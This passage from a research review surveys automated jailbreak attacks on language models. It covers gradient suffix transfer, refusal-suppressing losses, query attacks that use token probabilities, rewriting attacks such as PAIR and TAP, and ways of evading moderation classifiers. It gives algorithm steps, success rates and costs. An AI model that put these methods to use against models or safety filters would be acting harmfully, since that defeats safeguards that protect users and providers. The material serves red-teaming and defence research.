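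They proposed testing this by distilling Claude and GPT-4 and seeing whether the success rates rose. In their one related result, a suffix optimised on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had the highest average success across a set of other models. This average doesn't show whether Claude itself became easier to attack.

The suffixes also worked on PaLM-2 and Claude 1, so similarity to ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation. Adding Guanaco to the search raised success on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% and slightly lowered it on GPT-4. But only one suffix came from the larger set of models, so some of that difference could be luck.

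Hayase and colleagues found that model size affects transfer even within one family. They searched for suffixes on one Vicuna model using gradients from another. Gradients from the 13-billion-parameter model worked nearly as well on the 33-billion-parameter model as on the 13-billion model itself, but gradients from the 7- and 13-billion models worked poorly on each other. This was an easier test than reusing a finished suffix, because the search could still check every candidate's loss on the target.

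A shared architecture doesn't guarantee transfer either. *Snare* (2026) fine-tuned open models with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, as part of a defence against suffix attacks. Suffixes made on the original models almost never worked on the fine-tuned versions, or vice versa. This result comes from one defence and may not hold for ordinary fine-tuning, but it shows that a developer can break transfer without building a new model.

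Transfer also depends on how long the search runs. In Zou and colleagues' run on all four open models, the loss fell sharply in the first half and then levelled off, while success on the closed models rose in the first half and declined in the second. They read this as a sign of overfitting, in which the search eventually exploits peculiarities of the surrogates that the target doesn't share.

The attacker can see the surrogate's loss but not the success rate on the target, and the loss keeps improving slightly while the suffix transfers less well. To find the best stopping point, the attacker would have to query the target with intermediate suffixes. Zou and colleagues kept the suffix with the lowest loss from each run, so an earlier one might have transferred better.

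Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, replaced GCG's single 500-step run with ten runs of 30 steps, then continued the four most promising for 50 steps each, which kept the total at 500. With Llama-2-7B-Chat as the surrogate, average success on seven other models rose from 52.5% to 69.7%. Success on the surrogate itself also rose, from 43.7% to 78.7%. Less overfitting might explain some of the improvement on the other models, but the single long run was evidently also finding worse suffixes for the surrogate.

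### Exact strings don't transfer

The strongest evidence against the transfer view is the finding, mentioned earlier, that none of the suffixes Hayase and colleagues transferred produced an exact string. This is more striking because two of the four tests were between Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, one in each direction, and it is hard to think of a better surrogate for a model than another from the same family. The other two tests transferred suffixes from Vicuna-7B to Mistral-7B and to Google's small Gemma 2.

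Poor suffixes can't easily explain the zeros. When Hayase and colleagues kept Vicuna-13B as the surrogate but also let the search query the target, Vicuna-7B, for exact losses, the attack elicited 38.8% of the strings. With Vicuna-7B as its own surrogate, the attack elicited 79.1%. So prompts that force these strings exist, and a search can find many of them with an imperfect surrogate if it can check its progress on the target.

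One wrong token fails the exact-string test, so the target model has to reproduce the surrogate's output token for token. The zero scores on this test therefore limit the case for transfer but don't refute it. They matter a great deal if the attacker needs the model to output a particular command, and much less if the attacker only wants it to stop refusing.

*Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes direct transfer as limited. It cites a 2024 study by Meade, Patel and Reddy, which found that models trained on people's preferences between replies were resistant to transferred suffixes. Liu and colleagues instead searched on a surrogate model for a suffix that produced only an agreeable first token, then used that suffix as the starting point for a search on the target. Starting on Mistral raised success on Llama-2-7B-Chat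 from 19.5% to 28.9% with the same total number of steps. The surrogate's suffix did help on the target, but the second search needs the target's gradients, so the method can't be used against a closed model.

### One model and one request

Zou and colleagues assumed that a suffix must be optimized on several models and many requests to transfer well. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*. They used GCG to optimize one suffix for each of 50 AdvBench requests, using a single model each time, and then tried every suffix on all 50 requests. They classified the replies with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta.

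On Llama-2, suffixes succeeded 34% of the time on the requests they were made for, but the best of the 50 suffixes succeeded on 88% of all the requests. On the newer Llama-3, the figures were 2% and 18%. Even a suffix picked at random did better on average across all the requests than the suffixes did on their own requests. The 2023 results for Llama-2 showed the same odd pattern, with a universal suffix beating suffixes made for individual requests.

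A borrowed suffix can beat the one GCG finds for a request only if GCG misses the best possible suffix. Huang and colleagues conclude that GCG's searches end far from the optimum. When they repeated GCG with ten random seeds, the results varied widely, but some requests still tended to produce better suffixes than others. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), which made 100 suffixes per request, reports that some suffixes fail on the request they were made for but work on others. It finds that success depends on the model, the request and the strength of the suffix.

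A few suffixes, fewer than 10% of those tested, were both universal and transferable. Huang and colleagues suggest that these work by switching off the model's refusal mechanism, while the rest merely push it towards a particular opening. They designed a loss, called IRIS, to look for the former directly:

loss = −(1 − β) log p(y | prompt) + β Σ (r · h)².

The first term is close to GCG's usual loss, but y is text from the surrogate itself instead of a stock opening. Huang and colleagues obtained y by editing the surrogate's internal activations to suppress refusal and recording what it then wrote. In the second term, r is the "refusal vector", the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Each h is an activation at the last token of the input, and the sum runs over the model's layers. The dot product r · h measures how much of the refusal signal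 is present, so the loss penalises any suffix that leaves the signal in place. The weight β balances the two terms, and 0.75 worked best.

IRIS changes the search objective and works with different search methods. With GCG, it raised success on Llama-3 from 2% to 58% when each suffix was tested only on the request it was optimised for. Those suffixes also transferred to Vicuna and two versions of Mistral at rates of 82% to 90%, compared with 8% to 44% for ordinary GCG. Only 8% of the IRIS suffixes worked on Llama-2.

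For the commercial models, Huang and colleagues took the best suffix made on Llama-3 and tried it once on each of 50 new AdvBench requests. Success rates are in per cent:

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| IRIS with GCG | 86 | 30 | 22 | 22 |
| AutoDAN | 72 | 14 | 56 | 60 |
| IRIS with AutoDAN | 90 | 52 | 76 | 86 |

The paper's headline success rate of 76% on GPT-4o comes from combining IRIS with AutoDAN, which starts from a jailbreak written by a person. AutoDAN reached 56% without IRIS. A fully automatic suffix, made with GCG and IRIS, succeeded 22% of the time. IRIS added 20 points to each method on GPT-4o, which is good evidence that suppressing the refusal signal helps transfer, but much of the 76% comes from the handwritten text.

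IRIS with AutoDAN also worked on models that reason before answering, with success rates of 48% on OpenAI's o1-preview, 54% on o1-mini, 66% on o3-mini and 90% on DeepSeek's reasoning model. The same suffixes did somewhat worse on HarmBench, a separate set of 200 harmful requests, succeeding 56% of the time on GPT-4o and 43% on o1-mini. The drop is unsurprising because Huang and colleagues chose the suffixes using AdvBench.

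The claim that the attacker needs no access depends on how the best suffix was chosen. In the experiments on open models, the best suffix is defined separately for each pair of surrogate and target, using the target's replies. Choosing it this way would take an attacker 2,500 replies from the target, 50 for each suffix. For the commercial models, the paper's formula doesn't specify whose replies determined the ranking. According to a remark about costs, the single-suffix test needs only 50 replies per target, which implies that the suffixes were ranked without the target's replies. If so, this is real transfer, and the attacker needs only one message per request; otherwise, the attack depends on many queries beforehand.

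### Results on newer models

The more recent evidence points in different directions, partly because researchers mean different things by a transferred attack.

Xiao and colleagues report some of the highest rates. Their suffixes from Llama-2 succeeded 56.7% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (Flash-Lite in the paper's text) and 80.5% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. But their test prompt also includes an instruction on how to begin the reply. They give no success rate for that instruction without the suffix, so the suffix's contribution is unclear. The improvement over ordinary GCG, which scored 44.8% on Gemini with the same prompt, is easier to interpret than the total.

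Their results also show how much transfer depends on the target model. With ordinary GCG, suffixes made on Llama-2 worked 49.8% of the time on Yi-1.5-9B, another open model, while suffixes made on Yi worked only 6.5% of the time on Llama-2. Llama-2 is harder to attack, and similarity between the two models can't explain the gap because it is the same in both directions. The figures from Yi need some caution because the paper labels their standard deviations as placeholders.

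In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) trained a small neural network on 1,686 GCG suffixes, made on open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, to generate new suffixes that resemble successful ones. The generated suffixes succeeded on 99% of 100 AdvBench requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% with GPT-4o. An older generator, AmpleGCG-Plus, reached 1% on GPT-4o when its training suffixes came from Llama-2 alone and 22% when they also came from Vicuna and Guanaco, which supports the old advice to use several surrogates.

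These rates allow 100 different suffixes per request, so they are a poor guide to how often a single message would succeed. Rajput and Subramanyam varied the number of attempts on Llama-2-13B-Chat and found success rates of 96% with 100 suffixes, 48% with 15 and 5% with one. The attacker still doesn't optimise on the target, but a provider could see dozens of versions of the same request from one customer.

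Transfer worked much less well in Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They studied prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in an e-mail or web page that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the attacker's action, such as sending a particular e-mail. They used GCG to optimise text around the hidden instruction on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, and found that the resulting attacks did not transfer to GPT-5.

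This task differs from overcoming a refusal because the agent has to call the right tool with the right details. That makes it more like producing an exact string, where transfer had already failed. GCG was also fairly weak on the surrogate, succeeding only 24.1% of the time on Qwen3-4B, so it had little to transfer. But TAP, an automated attack that revises its prompts after reading the target's replies, succeeded against GPT-5 about 5% of the time. Hofer and colleagues conclude that having to query the target is still a meaningful barrier for attackers.

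## The case for token probabilities: search without gradients

Hayase and colleagues point out that each step of GCG uses the gradient to filter candidates, then compares the exact losses of those that remain. Only the filter needs the model's weights, and some providers have returned enough information through their APIs for a customer to make the comparison. An attacker who has another filter, or can do without one, can run the same kind of search on a closed model.

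Such a search avoids the main weakness of transfer because it can use the target's own scores to guide every step. But the attacker has to send the target hundreds or thousands of queries, which cost money.

### Greedy coordinate query

Hayase and colleagues built greedy coordinate query (GCQ) on this observation. The attack uses a surrogate model as the filter and keeps a buffer of the best prompts found so far, while GCG keeps only one prompt.

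1. Take the best prompt in the buffer.
2. Make a large number of copies, each with one token swapped at random.
3. Run the surrogate on every copy and keep the few that give the target text the lowest loss.
4. Query the target model for the exact loss of those few.
5. Add each of them to the buffer if it beats the worst prompt there, which then drops out.

In this form, GCQ doesn't use gradients, even from the surrogate. It runs the surrogate on every candidate, which the attacker can do on their own hardware. In the main test on an OpenAI model, the surrogate screened 256 candidates for each one the attacker paid OpenAI to score.

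The buffer also saves money by letting the program reject some candidates early. Each token of the target text can only add to the loss, so the program can stop scoring a candidate once its loss exceeds that of the worst prompt in the buffer. If that prompt has a loss of 6 and a candidate reaches 7 after two tokens of a ten-token target, the program doesn't score the other eight. Hayase and colleagues estimate that stopping early cut the cost of the attack by about 30%.

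A surrogate used this way can be much cruder than one used for transfer, because it only has to filter out unpromising swaps. The OpenAI test used the base version of Mistral-7B, which has had no refusal training. Hayase and colleagues consider this model unsuitable for a pure transfer attack, but it was good enough as a filter.

### Results on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct

The target was GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a text-completion model, which continues whatever text it receives instead of replying to a message. Hayase and colleagues ran GCQ on all 574 strings in their copy of AdvBench's exact-string test, with a limit of $1 of API use per string. The whole experiment cost $80, or about 14 cents a string. GCQ produced 79.6% of the strings for up to 10 cents each, and 86.0% for up to 20 cents each. These prices exclude the cost of running the surrogate, which took several days on a graphics processor.

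Much of the attack's success depended on the starting prompt. Hayase and colleagues began each search with a prompt that repeated the target string as many times as would fit, and in 161 cases (28%) the model continued the repetition without any search. GCQ still solved about 72% of the remaining 413 strings within 10 cents and about 81% within 20 cents. But the repetition probably helped with many of these too, since searches that began from random tokens succeeded on only 2 of the first 20 strings. Hayase and colleagues conclude that a low-budget search currently depends on a good starting point. The starting point hardly matters in attacks on image classifiers, and they take this difference as a sign that attacks on text are still fairly weak.

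Most of the failures were on strings longer than the 20-token prompt. When the researchers reran 39 of these with a 40-token prompt and a limit of $2, all 39 succeeded, at an average of 41 cents. The longer prompt had room for a full copy of the target and gave the search more tokens to adjust, so the rerun doesn't show which of these led to the successes.

A prompt also needed to work only once to count as a success. OpenAI's model gave slightly different probabilities for the same input across runs, even with a fixed random seed. On a second try, 519 of the successful prompts, or about 90%, produced their string again.

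The result is good evidence that an attacker can steer a closed model precisely without its weights, which transferred suffixes had failed to do. It is weaker evidence about refusals, because the attack's tokens were the model's entire input. That input contained no request for the model to refuse, and no chat markers separated it from the output.

### Doing without the surrogate

Hayase and colleagues also designed a strictly query-only version of GCQ. Without a surrogate to filter candidates, every random swap takes a query, so they tried to waste fewer queries. At each step, the program first tries one swap at each position to find which lowers the loss most. It then uses the step's remaining queries to try other tokens at that position. On Vicuna-7B, this version needed fewer queries than ordinary GCG, even though it used no gradients.

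Its test on a commercial system targeted a classifier, OpenAI's moderation service, which scores a text between 0 and 1 for each of several kinds of harmful content and flags any score that is too high. The attack searched for a suffix that reduced the sum of these scores. Without a suffix, the service left 34% of the AdvBench strings unflagged. A universal suffix of 20 tokens, optimised on 20 strings, raised this to 99.2% of the other 554. A five-token suffix reached 94.8%.

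The longer suffix took 2,000 requests to the service and the shorter one 40,000. Each request carried 32 texts, so the service scored about 64,000 texts for the longer suffix and 1.3 million for the shorter one. OpenAI didn't charge for the service at the time. Suffixes made for one string at a time were much quicker to find. After ten rounds of 32 texts, 91.4% of strings with a 20-token suffix passed unflagged. With the same number of queries, the attack got 87% of strings past Llama Guard.

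Fooling a classifier is easier than controlling a chatbot, because the attacker only has to lower a score and doesn't care what text the model would write next. Fooling a classifier also doesn't make any model comply with a request. But it shows that the argument about scores applies to filters as well as to the models behind them, and that a filter returning detailed scores gives an attacker something to optimise.

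### PAL, a surrogate-guided attack on refusals

Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, independently developed a similar attack and tested it on harmful behaviours instead of exact strings. They describe it as query-only, although it relies on a surrogate model, Vicuna-7B. PAL starts from a suffix found by running an improved version of GCG on the surrogate. At each step it uses the surrogate's gradients to propose swaps, discards three quarters of the candidates for their high loss on the surrogate, and queries the target about the rest. It then carries the suffix with the lowest loss on the target into the next step. PAL can also fine-tune the surrogate on the target's replies during the search, so that the two models respond more similarly to the kinds of suffixes being tried.

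The filter matters because queries are expensive. Sitawarin and colleagues calculate that GCG's usual 256,000 evaluations would cost $18 per request on GPT-3.5 Turbo, even if the API supplied the loss directly. They limited PAL to 25,000 queries. Scoring every target token for every candidate would have used these up in 21 steps, so PAL drops a candidate as soon as the model would depart from the target text. If the target is "Sure, here is a limerick about umbrellas" and a candidate leads the model to begin with "I", the probability of the remaining target tokens hardly matters.

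The researchers used 50 requests from AdvBench and measured success in two ways. The stricter measure counted only replies that reproduced the chosen opening word for word. For the other, two of the researchers read the replies and looked for harmful content that would help with the request. The researchers compared PAL with TAP, a rewriting attack, and with RAL, a version of PAL that has no surrogate and picks its swaps at random.

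| Target and attack | Exact opening | Harmful reply | Average cost to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, TAP | 0% | 4% | $3.85 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, RAL | 10% | 26% | $0.60 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, PAL | 38% | 48% | $1.54 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, PAL with fine-tuning | 36% | 42% | $1.93 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613), TAP | 4% | 80% | $1.34 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613), PAL | 28% | 78% | $0.24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613), PAL with fine-tuning | 18% | 84% | $0.40 |
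| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106), TAP | 8% | 58% | $1.68 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106), PAL | 16% | 70% | $0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106), PAL with fine-tuning | 12% | 74% | $0.88 |

The Llama-2 results are the most informative. Sitawarin and colleagues treated this open model as if it were accessible only through OpenAI's API. PAL succeeded on 48% of the requests, while TAP failed on almost all of them. RAL succeeded on 26%, which shows that the target's scores are useful even without a surrogate, and the 22-point gap between RAL and PAL roughly measures what the surrogate added. They didn't run RAL on GPT-3.5.

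On GPT-3.5 the advantage over TAP is less clear. For the older version, the difference between 84% and 80% is two requests out of 50. The TAP figure comes from TAP's developers, who had people check only the reply that an automated judge rated highest, whereas Sitawarin and colleagues read every reply PAL produced. PAL generates a full reply at every step, and a run counted as a success if any reply was harmful. For the newer version, Sitawarin and colleagues ran TAP themselves and read all of its replies too, and PAL was ahead by up to eight requests. Fine-tuning the surrogate changed the number of successful requests by two or three, with an increase on GPT-3.5 and a decrease on Llama-2, which is too little to conclude anything from.

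An attack can also draw out a harmful reply without producing the chosen opening. Of the 37 harmful replies that PAL with fine-tuning obtained from the newer GPT-3.5, only six began with that opening. Others began with a near variant or went straight into the content. The search had evidently weakened the model's tendency to refuse, even when it didn't produce the target text. The loss therefore seems to be a rather loose guide to success on the behaviour test, which helps to explain why an even simpler objective can work.

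### Random search on the first token

Andriushchenko and colleagues use a much simpler search. Their method appends a 25-token suffix, changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random position, and queries the target for the probability that its reply will begin with one particular token, such as "Sure". It keeps the change if the probability has gone up, and otherwise discards it and tries another. It needs no surrogate, shortlist or buffer, and it scores only that one token rather than a whole opening.

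In the umbrella example, suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 1%. If a change raises it to 1.3%, the program keeps that change, and the next one has to beat 1.3%. Each test needs only the probability of one token. The method uses less information than GCG, but each attempt takes little compute, so the program can make many of them. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 iterations and up to ten restarts, though one restart was usually enough.

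The search is quick on an open model. In the reported experiments, 4,000 iterations on Llama-3-8B took about 21 minutes on a single graphics processor. Most requests needed fewer than 200 iterations when the search began from a suffix that had already worked for an easier request, a technique called "self-transfer".

Andriushchenko and colleagues found that with very long suffixes, such as 60 tokens, the model often began with "Sure" and then answered an unrelated request. Longer suffixes were also harder to optimise. In contrast, Hayase and colleagues found that when the target was an exact string, a longer prompt made the failed attacks succeed. The two findings are compatible, since a search for an exact string checks every token of the output and would detect an unrelated answer.

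Another difficulty is that GPT-4 Turbo returned different probabilities for identical queries, so the program may keep a useless change that happened to score well, or throw away a good one. Andriushchenko and colleagues say this noise made the search less effective on OpenAI's models. Hayase and colleagues saw similar noise but ignored it because it was much smaller than the typical gap between the best and worst prompts in their buffer. Noise matters more in a search that accepts or rejects one small change at a time, because the scores being compared are closer together.

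### How much the suffix contributes

The perfect scores that Andriushchenko and colleagues report, on a set of 50 requests, come from combining the suffix with a hand-written template, a set of instructions about how the reply should begin and how the model should lay it out. GPT-4 was the judge, and only its top score of 10 out of 10 counted as a success. The researchers report results for the parts separately on several models:

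| Target | Template alone | Template and random search | Template, random search and reused suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o, with its own template | 72% | – | 100% |

On the Llama models, the template alone never succeeded, and every success came after the search began. GPT-4 Turbo is the only model here that never reached 100%, but its result is probably the best evidence that access to token probabilities helps an attack on a closed model of that period. The search and the reused suffix together raised the number of successful requests from 14 to 48.

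The GPT-4o results are harder to interpret. The standard template failed on every request, and adding random search barely helped. The researchers then wrote a new template for this model, which worked on 72% of requests before any search. They had refined it by hand while watching the model's token probabilities on one example, so the probabilities helped them write the template as well as run the search.

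The template mattered even more for R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. With the standard template, the full attack succeeded on only 12% of requests. A different template, built around an example of a compliant answer, succeeded on 90% with no suffix, and random search succeeded on the remaining five requests. The training had apparently taught R2D2 to refuse requests with a strange suffix, and the new template didn't resemble those. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that no single method is enough to test every model and that testers should adapt the attack to each one.

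None of these results shows how well random search works without a template. RAL comes closest, since it uses a plain request and random swaps. It succeeded on 26% of requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat. With the template, random search reached 50% on the same model, and a reused suffix raised that to 100%. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different budgets and judges, and because RAL scores more of the opening than just the first token. Still, it suggests that token probabilities alone give an attacker a moderate chance against a model like Llama-2, and that the perfect scores depend on combining them with other techniques, such as the template and a reused suffix.

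*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) independently reran the attack as a baseline for a new defence. On 100 requests from another benchmark, it succeeded 94% of the time on Qwen-2.5-7B, 85% on Llama-3-8B and 77% on Vicuna-13B. GCG's rates on the same models were 28%, 7% and 71%. The attack clearly works when other researchers run it, although its success rates were lower than the original ones despite a more lenient judge, which accepted any score above 5. The random search used its template, while GCG conventionally attacks the bare request, so the gap between them does not prove that token probabilities are better than gradients.

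### What providers return

All these attacks on closed models depend on features a provider can change. According to Sitawarin and colleagues, in early 2024 OpenAI's chat API returned logprobs for the five most likely tokens at each position, Cohere's returned them for the whole vocabulary, and Anthropic's returned none. Google's PaLM 2 text API was the most convenient for an attacker because it also scored text the customer supplied, so one query could give the loss for a complete target.

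OpenAI both restricted and expanded access to token probabilities. In 2023 it stopped returning scores for supplied text, so GCQ had to compute its loss from other features, at a cost that grew faster than the length of the target. In December 2023 it began offering logprobs for its chat models, which made random search on them possible. The March 2024 change then affected a feature that both GCQ and PAL relied on.

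That last change hindered GCQ and PAL more than random search. GCQ and PAL need the probability of every token in a chosen text, including tokens too unlikely to appear on the API's list, whereas random search needs only the probability of a single common word. Andriushchenko and colleagues, who by then could see the 20 most likely tokens, say it was often easy to get "Sure" onto the list by wording the prompt suitably. Their attack therefore survived a restriction that made attacks like GCQ much more expensive and perhaps useless. The restriction protected the model better against someone who wants an exact string than against someone who wants it to stop refusing.

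As of October 2026, OpenAI's reference page warns that support for individual parameters differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. It also lists shutdown dates for the versions that these papers attacked. The newer GPT-3.5 Turbo was due to shut down on 28 September 2026, and the GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o versions are due to shut down on 23 October. Once a version is shut down, nobody outside OpenAI will be able to repeat the experiments on it.

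Customers' access to logprobs from the newer models is less certain than the documentation suggests. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users compared test calls. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 returned logprobs for several alternative tokens. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned them for the chosen token, but requests for two or more alternatives produced a server error. One user later found that GPT-5.4 had started to return 20 alternatives, while its smaller version still failed. These tests were informal, and the users couldn't tell whether they had found a fault or a deliberate limit.

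If an API returns a score only for the token the model chose, and the model starts a refusal with "I", an attacker using random search can't tell whether "Sure" has become more likely. The attacker therefore can't measure gradual progress until the model changes its answer. If the API also returns scores for alternative tokens, the attacker can track progress from the beginning, provided that "Sure" is among them.

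Sitawarin and colleagues mention removing logprobs as a simple defence, but they note that this would make the API less useful to honest customers and wouldn't stop attacks like TAP that need only the model's text output. Anthropic withheld logprobs, but this gave some of its models little protection while a competitor still returned them. Andriushchenko and colleagues optimised a suffix on GPT-4 and sent it, with the template, to several versions of Claude. On Claude 3 Sonnet, the suffix raised the success rate from 2% with the template alone to 86% in a single attempt. On Claude 3 Haiku, the rate rose from 0% to 68%. The suffix made no useful difference on Claude 2.0, where the template alone already reached 92%, and it failed completely on Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus, even with 100 attempts per request.

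## The case for text replies alone

Several research groups argue that a realistic attacker sees only a model's written replies, and that these are enough for an attack. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) say in *Tree of Attacks* that keeping a model's details secret, a common industry practice, does not prevent attacks.

Text replies give a search much less guidance than token probabilities do. In the umbrella example, an attacker using random search could see the probability of "Sure" rise from 1% to 1.3%. An attacker who reads only the replies would probably see a refusal both times. That attacker needs another way to tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt, or enough attempts that telling them apart doesn't matter.

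### Suffix search and rewriting

Many text-only attacks use a language model to reword the whole request in ordinary prose, and most don't produce a suffix. A request for a limerick about umbrellas might become a request for a scene in which a poet entertains a queue of people in the rain. A suffix attack such as GCG tests whether added text can stop a model from refusing a request that still appears in full, while a rewriting attack tests whether the model recognises the request in another form. Rewriting also changes the input to a filter, because the prompt no longer ends in random-looking tokens.

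| Kind of search | Feedback | What happens to the request | What a filter sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model rewrites the prompt | The last reply and a judge's score | New wording replaces it | Fluent prose |
| Random variation | Only whether an attempt succeeded | The words stay, with garbled spelling | Misspelt text |
| Genetic search | How closely replies resemble a compliant one | It stays intact, with a suffix added | The request, then random tokens or an odd sentence |
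| A language model writes a suffix | A harmfulness score for each reply | It stays intact, with a suffix added | The request, then a readable phrase |

### Rewriting after each refusal

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known rewriting attack, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). An attacker language model receives the goal and writes a prompt. The target replies, and a judge decides whether the attack has succeeded. If not, the attacker receives the reply and the verdict, writes a short assessment of what to improve, and tries again. The attacker's context contains the whole exchange, but each prompt starts a new conversation with the target.

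Chao and colleagues ran up to 30 of these exchanges per request, each with at most three prompts, so a request could take 90 queries. They used 100 requests from a benchmark called JailbreakBench, with the open model Mixtral as the attacker. The judge was Llama Guard, which they chose because it seldom counted a harmless reply as a success, although it missed nearly half of the real ones. These are the results in the July 2024 version of the paper:

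| Target | Attack success rate | Average queries in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 56.0 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – |

The title's "twenty queries" slightly understates how many PAIR needs. Only two of the averages are below 20, and the averages exclude queries spent on requests that never succeeded. If every failed run used its full 90 queries, PAIR made about 22 queries per success on Vicuna, 121 on GPT-4 and 2,200 on Llama-2. Even the GPT-4 figure is far lower than the thousands of queries that score-guided searches can take.

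In the same test, GCG succeeded on 56% of requests with Vicuna and 2% with Llama-2. PAIR therefore did better than the gradient attack on Vicuna, but neither succeeded often on Llama-2, the more resistant model. (The GCG rate on Llama-2 is far below the one reported by Zou and colleagues, who used different requests and a different judge.) On Vicuna, PAIR took 34 seconds and cost about three cents per request, while GCG took 1.8 hours on a graphics processor.

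It isn't clear how much PAIR gains from reading the replies. Chao and colleagues found that PAIR was most likely to succeed on the first or second prompt of an exchange and that further prompts helped less and less, so they ran many short exchanges instead of a few long ones. *LIAR* (2024), which proposes a competing attack, attributes most of PAIR's success to repeated sampling of the opening prompt. The choice of story mattered more, since role-playing prompts alone were enough for 82 of the 88 requests that succeeded on Vicuna.

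Mehrotra and colleagues designed Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which extends PAIR in two ways. At each step the attacker model writes several variations of a prompt instead of one, and a second model, the evaluator, discards the ones that look unlikely to work before any are sent to the target. The evaluator then scores the target's replies, and the prompts that drew the highest-scoring replies become the starting points for the next step.

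On GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of a set of AdvBench requests with an average of 28.8 queries per request, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with 37.7. These averages include failed requests, so TAP used about 32 queries per success and PAIR about 63. On GPT-4o, TAP had a success rate of 94%, compared with 78% for PAIR, and used 60% fewer queries. Mehrotra and colleagues judged success both with GPT-4 and by reading the replies themselves.

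"Tree of Attacks" also reports results for TAP with each addition removed in turn. On GPT-4 Turbo, full TAP succeeded 84% of the time, but only 48% when the attacker model wrote a single variation at each step. Without pruning, the success rate stayed within 12 points of full TAP, but the attack needed nearly twice as many queries. Most of the improvement in success therefore came from trying more variations, which fits the evidence that sampling matters more to PAIR than repeated refinement.

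These results are now old, and TAP has not worked well on every model. It rarely worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat in tests by Sitawarin and colleagues, or on GPT-5 in 2026 tests by Hofer and colleagues. The task in the GPT-5 tests was harder than getting past a refusal, so those tests don't measure how much newer models have improved.

### Sampling random variations

If query-only attacks succeed mainly because of repeated sampling, an attacker may not need a second language model to write the prompts. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested this with a very crude method in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their program scrambles letters, changes capitals at random and alters some characters throughout the request, so the target might receive "wRite a lmierick aBout umbrlelas". If the target refuses, the program garbles the original request differently and tries again, without using anything from the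 refusal.

"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 requests from HarmBench. GPT-4o graded the replies, and the researchers reviewed every reply that it flagged. A reply counted as a success if it contained information relevant to the request, even if it was incomplete. The attack succeeded on 89% of requests with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single plain request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The attack also succeeded on 52% of requests with a version of Llama 3 defended by circuit breaking. All of these models date from 2024.

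With 100 versions of each request, the success rate was already 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on GPT-4o. The GPT-4o run cost $9.

The method works partly because models' outputs are partly random, so a request that usually fails may occasionally succeed. Garbling the request also helps, since on three leading models, 500 garbled versions succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as 500 repeats of the plain request. Hughes and colleagues think that garbling makes the replies more varied, so an unusual reply is more likely to appear. When they sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time. The attacker therefore ends up with one harmful reply and an unreliable prompt, whereas a universal suffix can be reused for many requests.

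Hughes and colleagues also found a regularity in how success grows with the number of samples, N. It roughly follows a power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% at 100 samples and 78% at 10,000, imply that b is about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in samples then cuts −log(ASR) nearly in half, which puts the success rate at about 62% for 1,000 samples and 88% for 100,000. The practical use is forecasting. From the first 1,000 samples, Hughes and colleagues predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text, though they tended to guess too low for the models that proved easiest to attack.

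*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the power law is clean. Other researchers had reported that the curve becomes exponential when N is large, which *Escaping Alignment* argues could result from the limited size of the test sets. It also finds that an attacker can sometimes save computation by collecting several replies to each garbled prompt, which Hughes and colleagues had found unhelpful. Forecasts far beyond the tested range, such as the 88% above, are therefore uncertain.

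This attack needs only text replies, but unlike PAIR and TAP, it produces garbled text. *LIAR* points out that people can easily spot such text and that a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, can block it.

### Evolving a suffix

Text replies can also guide the search for a true suffix. *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (Lapid, Langberg and Sipper, 2023) used a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by imitating natural selection. The candidates were suffixes of 20, 40 or 60 tokens that began as random strings.

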